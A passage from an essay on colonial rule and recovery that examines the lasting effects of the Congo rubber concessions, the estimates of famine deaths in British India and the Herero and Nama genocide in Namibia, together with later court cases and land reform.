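Lowes and Montero found such places along the edges of the two big northern rubber concessions, ABIR and Anversoise, which operated from 1892 to 1906. Europeans had mapped little of the interior when the state granted the concessions, so the contracts defined them by river basin. ABIR got the basin of the Maringa and Lopori rivers with a 25-kilometre margin, and Anversoise got that of the Mongala. The villages had no say in these borders, which match no modern administrative or ethnic boundary. Villages just inside had to supply rubber to the company, while similar villages just outside did not.

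The economists took household surveys from 2007 and 2014 and compared people living within 100 kilometres of the old borders. Their method, a regression discontinuity, estimates

y = α + γC + f(d) + Xβ + φ + ε

In this equation, y is an outcome such as years of schooling, and C is 1 for someone inside a former concession and 0 for someone outside. The term f(d) lets y change gradually with distance from the border, separately on each side. X covers age, sex and survey year, φ marks which concession is nearer, and ε is the remaining variation. The number of interest is γ, the jump in y at the border. If the two sides were alike before 1892, the concessions are the most likely cause of a jump.

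| Outcome | People compared within 100 km | Gap inside the border, 100 km sample | Gap in a narrower band (42–65 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 4,274 | 1.4 years less | 1.8 years less |
| Literacy | 4,266 | 15 percentage points lower | 19 points lower |
| Household wealth | 4,281 | About a quarter lower | About 30% lower |
| Women's height for age | 1,422 | 9 percentile points lower | 11 points lower |
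| Children's height for age | 1,314 | 9 percentile points lower | 9 points lower |

People in the sample averaged about five years of schooling, so a gap of 1.4 years is large. The estimate is imprecise because the respondents came from only 85 survey sites, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.6 years. The effect could therefore be small, but chance is a poor explanation because the results for schooling, wealth and height are all in the same direction.

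Several checks support the result. The two sides have similar rainfall, elevation and suitability for malaria and the tsetse fly, and where records exist, they had similar population densities before the concessions. The survey organisers randomly shift each site's coordinates to protect privacy, so Lowes and Montero dropped everyone within 10 kilometres of the border, and the gaps remained. Life in the middle of a river basin might differ from life at its edge for reasons unrelated to rubber, so they also looked for similar jumps at the edges of the country's other big basins and mostly found smaller ones. They found no sign that missions or later colonial investment had favoured one side, or that the gap was closing among younger people.

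The estimate is weakest on migration, because nobody recorded who fled the companies. If the most capable people escaped across the line and stayed there, part of the measured gap reflects their move rather than what the companies did to those who remained. The economists calculate that such selective flight would have had to be very common to explain the whole gap. The companies also policed movement, and chiefs had to answer for missing men.

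### Chiefs, trust and sharing

The concessions lasted only 14 years, so their effects a century later need explaining. In 2015 Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border of the former Anversoise concession. Colonial officials founded the town in the 1920s, so nearly everyone there traces their family to a village elsewhere. About half of the interviewees named a village inside a former concession.

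These villages were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief, in a sample where about half of villages did. The position more often passed down within a single "ruling" family. The companies had killed or removed chiefs who would not enforce the quotas and replaced them with compliant men, and the economists suggest that some of today's ruling families began with these appointments. Chiefs inside the old borders also took responsibility for fewer public services, such as maintaining roads and schools or settling disputes. Villagers did not respect these chiefs measurably less, so disobedience is unlikely to explain the difference.

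People with roots inside the concessions trusted others more, felt closer to them and agreed more strongly that income should be shared. The economists had expected the violence to leave people more suspicious, as other researchers had found for the slave trade. One explanation is that villagers whose chiefs could no longer protect them came to rely on each other, and passed the habit on.

The experimental evidence for generosity is weaker than the survey evidence. When participants divided a sum of money with a stranger, people from inside and outside the former concessions gave about the same. In a second game, one player earned money by tapping dots on a tablet, and another decided how much of it to take. People from the former concessions took about 5 percentage points more of the maximum. Lowes and Montero read this as support for redistribution, but it could also be self-interest.

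Two legacies of the rubber regime, bad chiefs and greater trust among neighbours, may sustain each other. People who can count on their neighbours would put less pressure on a bad chief, and would need their neighbours more because the chief is bad. The evidence for this loop is correlational, so it remains a hypothesis. In any case, it would be perverse to count greater trust as a benefit of the regime when people may have come to trust each other because no institution would help them.

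### How much the comparison can explain

The study gives good evidence that extra exposure to the rubber companies made places poorer a century later. It does not measure the total effect of Leopold's rule, because people outside the concessions also lived under his state and many suffered forced labour. Lowes and Montero therefore suggest their figures are a lower bound on the damage compared with no extraction.

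For the same reason, the border gap cannot explain why the Congo as a whole is poor. Concessions of all kinds once covered 60% of the country, and the economists estimate that national wealth would be about 40% higher without them. But they warn that this estimate is unlikely to be causal, since the other concessions had different histories and borders that coincide with modern political ones.

### Two readings of the damage

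The border results support the view that independence did not bring recovery. Almost half a century after 1960, people in the old concessions still had less schooling and were shorter than their neighbours. This does not show, however, that the damage was permanent. In Gemena, migrants who had themselves come from the former concessions had less education and lower incomes than other migrants, but the difference had disappeared among those whose parents or grandparents had moved. The sample is small, and families who move to town may not be typical, but the result suggests that a change of surroundings can undo the damage within a generation or two.

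Defenders of colonial rule tend to blame later failures on later rulers, and they have a case. Income per head was still rising more than a decade after Belgium left, and Belgian officials did not make Mobutu wreck the economy or Rwanda invade. Blaming the whole collapse on colonialism ignores the choices Congolese leaders made.

However, this argument fails for the gap at the concession borders. Mobutu ruled both sides of those borders, as the Belgians had before him. His misrule could lower incomes everywhere, but it cannot by itself explain why they are lower on one side. The companies created that difference, but later governments share responsibility for its persistence, because they might have removed it by building schools and holding chiefs to account.

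The division is less clear for the national collapse. Belgium left the country without officers or administrators, then backed a secession within two weeks of independence. Deutschlandfunk's *Familie des 1961 ermordeten Patrice Lumumba bereitet Klage gegen Belgien vor* (2026) reports that the Belgian and American governments supported Lumumba's removal. These decisions limited what any Congolese government could do in 1960, but they explain much less about the state of the country in 1990, when Mobutu had been in power for 25 years.

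### Belgium's apologies and its court cases

Belgian institutions have accepted some responsibility, mostly in carefully limited terms. In 2001, after a parliamentary inquiry, Belgium acknowledged moral responsibility for Lumumba's death. The Catholic Church apologised in 2017 for its part in taking mixed-race children from their families, and Prime Minister Charles Michel apologised for the state in 2019, as Belga News Agency's *Belgian state convicted of systematic abduction of mixed-race children in colonial-era Congo* records. In 2020 King Philippe expressed his "deepest regrets for these past wounds" but did not apologise. In 2022 Belgium returned a tooth, all that remained of Lumumba, to his family. That December, a parliamentary commission on the whole colonial past broke up because its members could not agree on whether to apologise.

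Five women born in the Belgian Congo between 1948 and 1952 sued Belgium over a policy of removing children of white fathers from their Black mothers. The authorities had put them in religious institutions and abandoned them there at independence. In 2021 a Brussels court dismissed the claim. According to the American Society of International Law, it held that crimes against humanity still required a link to an armed conflict when the girls were taken. The Court of Appeal reversed this ruling on 2 December 2024 and awarded each woman 50,000 euros. Belgium's highest court rejected the state's appeal on 22 May 2026.

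The appeal court ordered Belgium to pay compensation but had no power to find it criminally guilty, as Verfassungsblog's *For the Sole Reason of Being Born Mixed-Race* (2025) points out. The women's lawyer was therefore wrong to call the ruling the first conviction of a European state for a colonial crime against humanity, a claim made to AFP and reported in TRT Afrika's *Belgium loses case on abduction of mixed-race children in colonial DR Congo*. The abductions took place after 1908, in the years when Belgium was presenting the Congo as a model colony, and may have affected around 15,000 children there and in Rwanda and Burundi.

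The Lumumba case ended without a trial. His son François filed a criminal complaint in 2011 against ten Belgians. On 17 March 2026 a Brussels court ordered the only one still alive, the 93-year-old former diplomat Étienne Davignon, to stand trial for war crimes over Lumumba's unlawful detention and transfer. He denied all the charges, according to *Belgian ex-diplomat facing trial over Congo leader's murder dies*, and prosecutors did not accuse him of direct involvement in the killing. His death on 18 May extinguished the case, according to *Assassination of Lumumba* (2026), a statement from ECCHR, a legal group that works with the family. In July the family was preparing a civil suit against the Belgian state.

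Other claims are still open. In June 2026 the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, asked Belgium to return human remains that colonial collectors had taken as trophies or specimens. Belgium has no law that provides for their return, and BX1's *Le gouvernement congolais demande officiellement à la Belgique la restitution* reports that a minister hoped to submit a draft law to the government in the autumn.

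### The end of rule and the repair of its effects

Subjugation ended in the Congo on 30 June 1960, but judging whether the losses and harm it caused were repaired requires separate evidence. A court awarded the five women compensation when they were in their seventies, which could not give them back a childhood with their mothers. In the old concessions, the border comparison indicates that many people still have worse prospects than they would have had without the rubber companies.

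Independence removed the Belgian governor-general but not the hereditary chiefs whose families may owe their position to the rubber companies. Fifty-five years later, many villagers in the former concessions still had no vote on who ran their village.

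## Famines in British India and independence in 1947

Researchers could compare Congolese villages on either side of an old concession border, but India had no such border because by the 1870s Britain controlled all of it, directly or through princes who answered to a British viceroy. Famines had also struck the subcontinent long before the British came. Three great droughts between 1876 and 1900 led to famines that killed more than 10 million people. Another famine killed about 2 million in Bengal in 1943–44, three years before British rule ended.

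Few historians would deny that these famines were catastrophes for the people who lived through them, but historians disagree about how many of the deaths to attribute to British rule. The answer depends on what they compare the famine with. Comparing deaths in a famine year with deaths in the ordinary years before it gives the number of people the famine killed. To estimate how many of them the government could have saved, a historian has to imagine better policy in the same drought. To measure the effect of the conquest itself, a historian would have to compare what happened with what would have happened if Britain had never ruled India, and there is no data for that.

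### The droughts of 1876–78 and 1896–1900

Most Indian farmers depended on the monsoon rains of July to September. When the rains failed, farmers sowed less, so field labourers lost their work just as food prices rose sharply. Village artisans lost their customers. Families sold what they had and wandered in search of food or work.

According to Maharatna's *The Demography of Indian Famines* (1992), the government left prices and the grain trade to the market during famines. It offered the destitute work on public projects at subsistence wages, and gave cooked food or small sums of cash to those who could not work. Before providing this relief, officials tested whether there was a famine, sometimes by opening relief works far away to see whether people were desperate enough to walk there.

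Another demographer, Tim Dyson, found in *On the Demography of South Asian Famines Part I* that in all three famines the main wave of deaths came a full year after food prices rose, when the rains had already returned. Malaria probably played a major part. As in the Congo, many who died of disease had first gone hungry for months. The delay also gave officials plenty of warning.

Official death tolls covered only areas the government had declared famine-stricken. Maharatna instead took the death rate for all India in each famine year and subtracted the average for the five years before. He then multiplied the result by a factor to correct for deaths that village watchmen had failed to report. In the 1870s this factor was 1.74, so watchmen were recording fewer than six deaths in ten. For the 1890s he gives a lower estimate based on all five earlier years and a higher one that leaves out years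 of abnormal mortality.

| Famine | Estimates from official figures | Maharatna's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1876–78 | 5.6–6.1 million | 8.2 million |
| 1896–97 | 5.15 million | 2.6–4.1 million |
| 1899–1900 | 3.25 million | 3.0–4.4 million |

BRANCH, a scholarly website on nineteenth-century Britain, gives a wider range of 6 to 11 million deaths for the famine of 1876–78 alone. Maharatna's figures for the three famines total 14 to 17 million. Sweeney, writing on the finance of India's railways, cites a total of 13 to 16 million from Tirthankar Roy, an economic historian who firmly denies that British rule caused the famines. The dispute over blame is therefore not mainly about the number of dead.

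In *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, Roy blames the famines on the weather. In 1877, the driest year between 1871 and 1978, rainfall was 30% below the long-term average, and in 1896 and 1899 it was about 25% below. The dry Deccan plateau suffered most because, unlike northern India, it has no rivers fed by Himalayan snow. When the monsoon failed there, people drank infected water and died of cholera.

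Drought explains why the crops failed, but critics of British rule argue that India still had enough food and that the poor could not get it. In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, the social scientist Dylan Sullivan and the anthropologist Jason Hickel accuse the British of exporting millions of tons of grain and collecting taxes and rents even in the worst droughts. Roy replies by citing a 1987 article by the economist Martin Ravallion, who found that exports fell after bad harvests and rose after good ones, so that trade steadied the food supply.

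Food can still leave a hungry country even when exports fall in a bad year. But a ban on exports would not by itself have fed a labourer without wages. He needed to be given food or the money to buy it, so relief mattered a great deal.

The government knew how to provide relief. In 1873–74 it met a drought in Bihar by importing rice from Burma and spending freely, and very few people starved, but many officials thought the operation extravagant. In the next famine, according to Sullivan and Hickel, the viceroy, Lord Lytton, threatened to imprison people who handed out food to the poor. The huge death toll led to a Famine Commission, whose 1880 report became the basis of the Famine Codes, instructions for recognising and relieving famine. By July 1900 a fifth of the population of the Central Provinces was on relief, according to Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, but about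 3 million people or more still died in that famine.

### Bengal in 1943

No drought preceded the Bengal famine. Japan captured Burma in early 1942 and cut off its rice exports to Bengal. That October, a cyclone destroyed crops near the coast. The army and refugees from Burma needed food, government controls disrupted trade, and merchants hoarded rice as its price rose. By August 1943, rice in Calcutta cost more than eight times its pre-crisis August price. Yet the official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated the year's shortage at only about three weeks' supply.

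The economist Amartya Sen made Bengal a central example of his theory of famine. He argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, such as wages or goods to sell, which can happen even when the shops are full. Agricultural labourers suffered most in Bengal, as the theory would predict. The historian Mark Tauger has challenged Sen's production figures, and Sen denied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that he had taken them all from crop forecasts. If the harvest was worse than Sen believed, shortage mattered more, but the government also had more reason to act early. It provided little direct relief before September 1943, by which time the death rate had risen alarmingly.

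Sullivan and Hickel make the more serious charge that Churchill's government caused the famine through a deliberate policy of reducing Indian incomes. Maharatna describes a government that failed to control prices and distribute food. That failure is enough to hold the government responsible for many deaths, whatever it intended.

The Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths and Sen about 3 million. Siegel uses 3.5 million in *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* (2018), and Newsinger puts the toll at perhaps 5 million in *The Famished Raj*. Maharatna found registration reports for the whole of Bengal that earlier researchers had not used. He used the falling trend in death rates from 1931–42 to project the rate expected without a famine. For 1943, the projected rate was 29.4 deaths per 1,000 people, while the actual rate was 46.5. In a population of 62 million, the difference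 of 17.1 per 1,000 comes to about 1.06 million excess deaths. Another 0.86 million in 1944 and 0.15 million in 1945 bring the total to 2.1 million. Different assumptions about unreported deaths give totals from 1.8 million to 2.4 million.

Maharatna's and Sen's estimates differ partly because they use different baselines for normal deaths. For East Bengal, Sen used a Pakistani census report that took 540,000 deaths a year as normal, while Maharatna puts the figure at about 790,000. Over three years, that correction reduces East Bengal's registered excess deaths from 1.7 million to less than 1 million.

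The incoming viceroy, Archibald Wavell, called the famine "one of the greatest disasters that has befallen any people under British rule". Siegel describes how photographs and films made the famine a national cause and strengthened the demand for self-rule.

### Fifty million or 165 million excess deaths

These estimates cover particular famines, but Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, estimated India's excess deaths over four decades, using death rates that demographers had reconstructed from the censuses. They put the figure at 50 million relative to India's own death rate in the 1880s, and 165 million relative to England's in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

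The calculation for each decade is

excess deaths = population × (actual death rate − baseline rate) × 10 years

The populations in the next table are approximate averages, worked out from their totals.

| Decade | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Population | Excess over India's 1880s rate (37.2) | Excess over England's early rate (27.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | 270 million | 0 | 27 million |
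| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 282 million | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 292 million | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 305 million | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | | 50 million | 165 million |

About 480 million people died in India in those forty years. Lowering the baseline death rate by one per 1,000 people a year adds about 11.5 million excess deaths over the period. The next table gives the totals for five baselines.

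| Baseline, deaths per 1,000 a year | What it represents | Excess deaths, 1881–1920 |
|---|---|---|
| 27.2 | England, sixteenth and seventeenth centuries | 165 million |
| 33 | Roughly India's rate in 1921–41, from figures Roy gives | 98 million |
| 37.2 | India, 1881–90 | 50 million |
| 40 | A higher guess at the normal rate | 18 million |
| 41.6 | India's own average for 1881–1920 | 0 |

The last row is zero by construction, since a population can't have excess deaths over its own average.

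Sullivan and Hickel justify the English baseline by citing the economic historian Robert Allen, who thinks Indian living standards around 1600 may have matched those in the developing parts of western Europe. But similar wages do not imply similar death rates in countries with different climates and diseases. India's life expectancy did not reach the early English level of 35.8 years until 1950. The 1880s baseline is safer because it comes from India itself, though it could be wrong in either direction. Mortality may have been unusually low that decade because there was no major famine, or it may already have risen under British rule, as Sullivan and Hickel believe.

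Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, gives some support for a rate of about 33. He suggests that, on one reading of the death registers, the half-century from 1870 to 1920 was unusually lethal and the lower rates of the 1920s and 1930s were a return to earlier levels. This would put the excess near the 100 million in the title of Sullivan and Hickel's Al Jazeera article, *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*. But Tumbe also points out that the period had three of the worst droughts on record, so even if 98 million is the right excess over normal years, British rule did not cause all of those deaths.

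The causes of death raise the same difficulty. Sullivan and Hickel cite an estimate of some 20 million deaths from the 1918 influenza, almost as many as all the excess deaths they count for that decade relative to the 1880s death rate. According to Maharatna's figures, the famines of 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1907–08 together killed roughly 8 to 12 million people. That leaves about 20 million of the 50 million excess deaths for plague, malaria and all other causes, though this figure is rough because the estimates use different baselines. The famine of 1876–78, the deadliest, is outside the period.

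British policy may have made the influenza worse. Sullivan and Hickel cite the writer Mike Davis, who argues that grain requisitions had left people malnourished. But influenza killed people all over the world in 1918, so Britain cannot be responsible for every Indian death from it. Sullivan and Hickel admit that nobody knows India's death rate before colonial rule and that their total depends on the rate they assume. Other writers often omit this caveat. Physics Today's *Revisiting science and colonialism* lists the 165 million among colonial death tolls without mentioning that the figure uses an English death rate as its baseline.

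### Roy's objections

Roy's most basic objection is that nobody can compare famines under the British with earlier ones. British officials kept statistics, whereas historians of earlier centuries depend on travellers and on court writers paid to praise their kings. If those writers mentioned only one famine in fifty years, there may have been others they left out. This is a strong point against any claim that Britain made famines more frequent, and equally against any claim that they were just as bad before.

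Sullivan and Hickel rely on wages to fill the gap, and Allen's estimates show that real wages fell 23% between 1595 and 1961. Roy objects that the early figures give little information about who did what work and on what terms, and that nearly all come from the north and none from the Deccan. Sullivan and Hickel also claim that extreme poverty rose under British rule from under 23% of Indians to over 50%. Their article takes the lower figure from surveys in Bihar in about 1810 and cites household surveys from the 1980s, more than thirty years after the British left, for the higher one.

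Their argument about the north is stronger than Roy's. Roy asks why, if British rule caused the deaths, it spared the Indo-Gangetic plain. Citing Dyson, they reply that northern India's death rate rose from 41.2 per 1,000 in the 1890s to 47.6 in the 1900s and was well above the south's. The north was not spared, although its high death rate in the 1900s is not evidence about what caused the Deccan famines of the 1890s.

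Roy also argues that a good theory must explain why famines ended as well as why they happened. Dryland famines in the Deccan stopped after 1900, although droughts continued. He credits railways, wells, cholera control and the Famine Codes, and asks why "colonial apathy" should have vanished in that year. His date is too early for India as a whole, since a famine centred on the United Provinces, in the north, killed 2 to 3 million people in 1907–08. And if the same rulers could prevent famine deaths once they had better policies, their earlier policies help to explain the earlier deaths. Roy would reply that they had lacked the money and information to do more. That may explain why they did not provide more wells and railways earlier, but it does little to excuse punishing private charity.

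Developing Economics' *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (2023) defends Sullivan and Hickel differently, arguing that their research was about welfare under capitalism and made no original claim about the causes of famine. That fairly describes their main subject, but their research article states that British policy "induced serial famines", and in their reply to Roy they attribute the whole mortality crisis to colonial policy.

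Dyson's work offers evidence for both sides. He found that malaria probably killed many famine victims, which makes it harder to attribute the deaths to starvation alone. But Sullivan and Hickel quote his view that the link between independence and India's progress in health was "far from coincidental".

### Sen's claim about famine and democracy

Sen argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, and independent India was his leading example. In his account, a famine usually threatens only a small share of a country's people, so a government can prevent it cheaply by giving those people work or money. Ministers who face elections, an opposition and a free press have strong reasons to do so, whereas the viceroys of British India did not answer to Indian voters.

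India also had no major famine between 1908 and 1943, when it was under British rule and had very limited democracy. Historians have attributed this to better relief, railways, more stable harvests and immunity among the survivors of earlier epidemics. Independence therefore cannot be the whole reason that famine ended, but the droughts after 1947 do allow a test of how elected governments responded.

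In Bihar, two failed monsoons cut the food harvest of 1966–67 to 48% of normal. India imported large amounts of American wheat, and many writers praised the relief effort as a triumph. The economist Jean Drèze found little evidence for the praise and thought officials had directed relief badly. About three-quarters of deaths in Bihar went unregistered, so Maharatna compared infant mortality with its earlier trend. In 1967 it was only 1% above trend statewide, but about 30% above in Gaya, Palamau and Singhbhum, where the harvest was worse than average. These data neither prove nor rule out a large death toll.

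The evidence is better for Maharashtra, where cereal production in 1972–73 fell to less than half its level of five years earlier. From January to September 1973, relief works employed an average of 6% of the state's population, and nearly one person in five in the districts of Bhir and Osmanabad. Maharatna estimates between 70,000 and 133,000 excess deaths in a population of about 50 million, or at most 0.3%, compared with about 3.4% in Bengal. Deaths also rose less in the drought-prone districts, where relief was most plentiful, than in the east, where harvests were better but fewer people were on relief works. Maharashtra therefore supports Sen's claim about major famines, but Indian democracy did not prevent famine deaths altogether.

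Bangladesh is harder for Sen to explain because it had an elected government during its 1974 famine, three years after independence from Pakistan. Floods had destroyed crops and jobs, and the price of rice rose sharply. The government acknowledged about 26,000 deaths, and some independent estimates are as high as 1.5 million. Sen's defenders can point out that the government was becoming authoritarian and abolished rival parties early in 1975. But if a government stops counting as a functioning democracy whenever it fails to prevent a famine, no evidence could refute Sen's claim. It is safer to say that elections and a free press make famine much less likely.

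Independence offers little protection against famine without a free press and competitive elections. China was independent during the famine of 1959–61, which killed perhaps 30 million people. Officials exaggerated the harvests, and the state took grain that villages needed to eat. No newspaper or opposition party could expose what was happening, and the people had no way to remove the government.

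Yet Sen also used China to argue against complacency about India. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Drèze compared the two countries' ordinary death rates, which were 12 per 1,000 in India and 7 in China. In an Indian population of 781 million, the difference was 3.9 million deaths a year, so every eight years India had about as many extra deaths as China had in its whole famine. This count depends on using the Chinese rate as the baseline, and that rate was lower than any the British achieved in India. Still, the comparison shows how many people can die early in a country that has no famines. Chronic hunger rarely makes headlines, so the political pressure that Sen describes does much less to end it.

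### Partition

Britain announced in February 1947 that it would leave India by June 1948. The last viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, then brought the date forward to August 1947. The main political parties had failed to agree on a united India, so the country split into India and Pakistan. A British lawyer, Cyril Radcliffe, had about five weeks to draw a border through Punjab and Bengal, and the government published it two days after independence.

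Between 12 and 15 million people fled or migrated across the new borders, most of them Muslims going to Pakistan and Hindus and Sikhs going to India. Armed groups from all three communities massacred villagers and trainloads of refugees and abducted tens of thousands of women. Estimates of the dead range from about 200,000 to 2 million, and 1 million is a common figure. Nobody kept a reliable count, and many refugees died of disease and exhaustion rather than violence.

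Historians divide the blame for Partition between Britain's haste, the Indian leaders who could not agree and the people who did the killing. Whoever was to blame, Partition matters for the argument about benign subjugation, which treats the end of foreign rule as the moment of recovery. For families driven out of Lahore or Amritsar, that moment was a disaster. A longer or better-planned handover might have saved many of them, but this is uncertain because serious communal killings had begun a year earlier.

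### Were the earlier deaths avoidable?

India's improvement after independence makes the earlier deaths look worse, though people who call subjugation benign take comfort from such improvement. Independent India still had severe droughts, and for decades it produced little more grain per person than before 1947, yet no drought killed people on the scale of 1877. Failed rains evidently did not make millions of deaths inevitable.

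The comparison needs care, because ministers in 1973 had lorries, modern medicine and large grain reserves that Lytton did not have. British officials' own actions at the time are better evidence. They had prevented mass starvation in Bihar in 1874, before the worst of the famines. They had about a year between the rise in prices and the peak in deaths. By 1943 the Famine Codes had existed for sixty years, but the Bengal government never formally declared a famine under them.

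No one can say exactly how many people better relief would have saved. The lowest estimates for the three drought famines add up to about 11 million deaths. If better relief could have prevented only a quarter of these, it would have saved almost 3 million people. This calculation requires no assumptions about Mughal wages, early modern England, or how India would have fared without the British.

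A child who starves in an unavoidable famine loses as much as one who starves in a preventable famine. But the more preventable the deaths were, the harder it is to call the outcome benign.

### Population growth under colonial rule

India's population grew by about 13% between the 1880s and the 1910s. A defender of British rule might cite this growth as evidence that there was no catastrophe. It is good evidence that the British were not exterminating Indians, and it distinguishes India from Leopold's Congo, where the population fell.

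But a population grows whenever births exceed deaths, even if both are very high. Growth of 13% in thirty years is about 0.4% a year. With deaths averaging almost 42 per 1,000, births must have been about 46. Life expectancy in the 1910s was 22 years. India's population grew because women bore many children, even though a great many of those children died young.

According to BRANCH, some British journalists in the 1870s blamed the famines on India having too many people for its land. It is odd to blame the famines on population growth and also cite that growth as evidence that they did little harm. Before the famine of 1943, Bengal's population had been growing by almost 1.9% a year. At that rate, other people could have made up for a loss of 2.1 million in about two years.

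## The Herero and Nama, and the independence of Namibia

The Herero and the Nama, two peoples of what is now Namibia, lost a far larger share of their population than Bengal did in the famine of 1943–44. Between 1904 and 1908, German forces killed or caused the deaths of most of the Herero and perhaps half of the Nama. Namibia became a sovereign state on 21 March 1990, so anyone who judges recovery by whether a territory became independent would count this as one. Yet the Herero and Nama now make up only about 9% of Namibia's population, and most of the land they lost still belongs to others.

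### The war of 1904–1908

Germany claimed the territory in 1884 and called it German South West Africa. The Herero, or Ovaherero in their own language, kept cattle in the centre of the country, and the Nama lived further south. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, exploited rivalries between their leaders while settlers and speculators acquired land. In the late 1890s a cattle plague killed most of the Herero herds and drove many people into debt or wage labour. Settlers could kill Africans with little fear of punishment. On 12 January 1904 the Herero rose under their chief, Samuel Maharero, and killed between 123 and 160 Germans. Most of the dead were farmers and traders, and the rebels generally spared women, children and missionaries.

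The German government put General Lothar von Trotha in command. In August his troops attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau where tens of thousands had gathered with their cattle. Most of the Herero escaped south-east into the Omaheke, an almost waterless part of the Kalahari. German soldiers pursued them from one water hole to the next, guarded some holes, poisoned others and set up a line of posts along the desert's edge. About 40,000 people died there, many of them from thirst.

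On 2 October Trotha proclaimed that the Herero must leave the country and that his troops would shoot any Herero found inside its borders, armed or unarmed. He said he would no longer take in women and children. The same day he ordered his soldiers to fire over the heads of women and children so that they would run away.

On its face this was an expulsion, and the historian Jürgen Zimmerer accepts in *The German Empire and Genocide* that expulsion alone, however brutal, would not have been genocide. His case for genocide rests on a letter Trotha sent to the General Staff two days later. "I believe that the nation as such must be destroyed," Trotha wrote, adding that if this proved impossible his troops must drive the Herero out. He also expected patrols to find small groups returning from the desert and "gradually finish them off". Some historians still doubt that he meant to kill every Herero.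 But people he drove into a desert without water were likely to die there, so in practice expelling them differed little from killing them. No comparable letter exists for Leopold's Congo.

Emperor Wilhelm II withdrew the order in December, after the chief of the General Staff advised that Trotha could not carry it out. By then most of the deaths in the desert had happened. Soldiers and missionaries rounded up the survivors and sent them to concentration camps, where three-quarters of the prisoners were women and children. Most of the Nama had also rebelled in late 1904, under Hendrik Witbooi. Trotha offered peace to those who surrendered, but the authorities broke that promise and put them in the camps too. The prisoners built railways, roads and harbours on rations of rice and flour that they often had no way to cook. About half of the prisoners died.

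### Starting populations and the share who died

No one had counted the Herero before the war. The Katholische Akademie in Bayern, a Catholic academy in Bavaria, puts their population at about 80,000 in 1884, while nex24's *Herero-Völkermord* (2026) gives 60,000 to 80,000. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *The Anatomy of Negation* cites a historian's estimate of 80,000 to 100,000 in 1903. Some writers put Herero deaths as low as 24,000, which implies a prewar population of about 40,000.

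The number of survivors is better known. A German census a few years after the war found 15,130 Herero, according to a teaching document from UQTR, a university in Quebec. About 2,000 others had escaped to British Bechuanaland, now Botswana, or to the Ovambo kingdoms in the north. The table therefore uses 17,000 as the number of survivors.

| Herero before the war | Loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
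| 40,000 | 23,000 | 58% |
| 60,000 | 43,000 | 72% |
| 80,000 | 63,000 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 83,000 | 83% |

The share lost depends much less on the starting figure than it did in the Congo, because so few Herero were left that even the lowest starting figure implies a loss of more than half. The losses in the table only approximate the death tolls. Births after the war would hide some of the deaths, and the census may have missed people in hiding. If it missed 5,000, the loss from a starting population of 80,000 would be 73% instead of 79%.

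About 10,000 Nama survived, which means half died if the original population was 20,000, and a third if it was 15,000. DT Next's *Germany’s genocide in Namibia* also puts the loss at a third, but with 10,000 deaths, which would require an original population of 30,000.

Zimmerer thinks arguments over the totals are fruitless, because the legal definition of genocide depends on the perpetrators' intent. He is right about the definition, but the totals still matter for judging recovery.

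### From the camps to independence

In 1907 the colonial government confiscated all Herero land and most Nama land. It banned the Herero from owning cattle, made Africans carry passes and limited how many families could live together on a settler's farm. Kössler (2007) argues in *Genocide, Apology and Reparation* that these rules left people no way to make a living except wage labour and prevented them from rebuilding their communities. He therefore treats the confiscations as part of the genocide, regardless of how many people died.

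South Africa conquered the colony in 1915 and later governed it under a League of Nations mandate. Many Herero used the change of rulers to leave their employers and settle on vacant land. But South Africa gave farms to Afrikaans-speaking settlers, moved Africans into reserves and extended apartheid to the territory. In 1968 it created a "homeland" called Hereroland in dry country on the edge of the Kalahari.

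SWAPO, the main liberation movement, fought South African rule from the 1960s and won United Nations-supervised elections in 1989. Independence the next year gave Herero and Nama adults an equal vote in a sovereign state. It came 106 years after Germany claimed their land and 82 years after the camps closed.

### Population and farmland since 1990

The 2023 census counted 178,987 Herero, or 5.9% of Namibia's population, according to The Namibian's *Aakwanyama, Aandonga and Ovaherero named largest ethnic groups in Namibia*. The Nama were 3.1%. Namibia now has more than twice as many Herero as it probably had before the war, so their numbers have recovered.

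The Herero share of the population has not recovered. If about 80,000 of the territory's 200,000 to 250,000 people were Herero in 1884, they made up between 32% and 40%. The 15,130 whom the Germans counted after the war equalled about 7% of the 229,000 people in the 1921 census. Since then the Herero population has grown almost as fast as the rest. The early figures are rough, and censuses may have defined ethnic groups differently, but nearly all of the fall in the Herero share seems to date from four years of war and camps.

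In a democracy, a people's share of the population affects how much influence it has. The Ovambo lived in the far north, beyond the area Germany effectively occupied, and settlers did not take their land. Three Ovambo groups alone now make up 39% of Namibians, and SWAPO, which has governed since independence, draws much of its support from their region. The Ovambo also suffered under South African rule and fought hard to end it. Still, Namibia's record as a territory that recovered depends heavily on people who largely escaped the German war.

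Land distribution has changed slowly. At independence, fewer than 5,000 mainly white farmers held 48% of the territory, according to a land profile by Rick de Satgé, and the new constitution protected their property. The government bought farms from owners who chose to sell. By 2018 it had acquired 496 farms for resettlement, totalling about 3 million hectares, according to Atlas of Namibia's *Land rights and management*. President Hage Geingob told a conference that year that the policy had "not delivered results" (BSS/AFP 2019).

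| Owner of freehold farmland, 2018 | Million hectares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White Namibians | 27.9 | 70% |
| Previously disadvantaged Namibians | 6.4 | 16% |
| Government | 5.5 | 14% |

The figures come from New Era's *Blacks own only 16 percent of farmland*. Freehold farms cover only part of Namibia, and Namibian Sun's *Where govt waivered* puts communal land at another 35%. White farmers therefore own about a third of the country, while white people are 1.8% of its population. The figures do not show how much land Herero and Nama farmers have. The government has not tied resettlement to the land that families lost under German rule, so even a faster land reform could give that land to people from elsewhere.

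### Territory, people or individual

Someone who wants to record whether Namibia recovered from conquest must first decide what to count.

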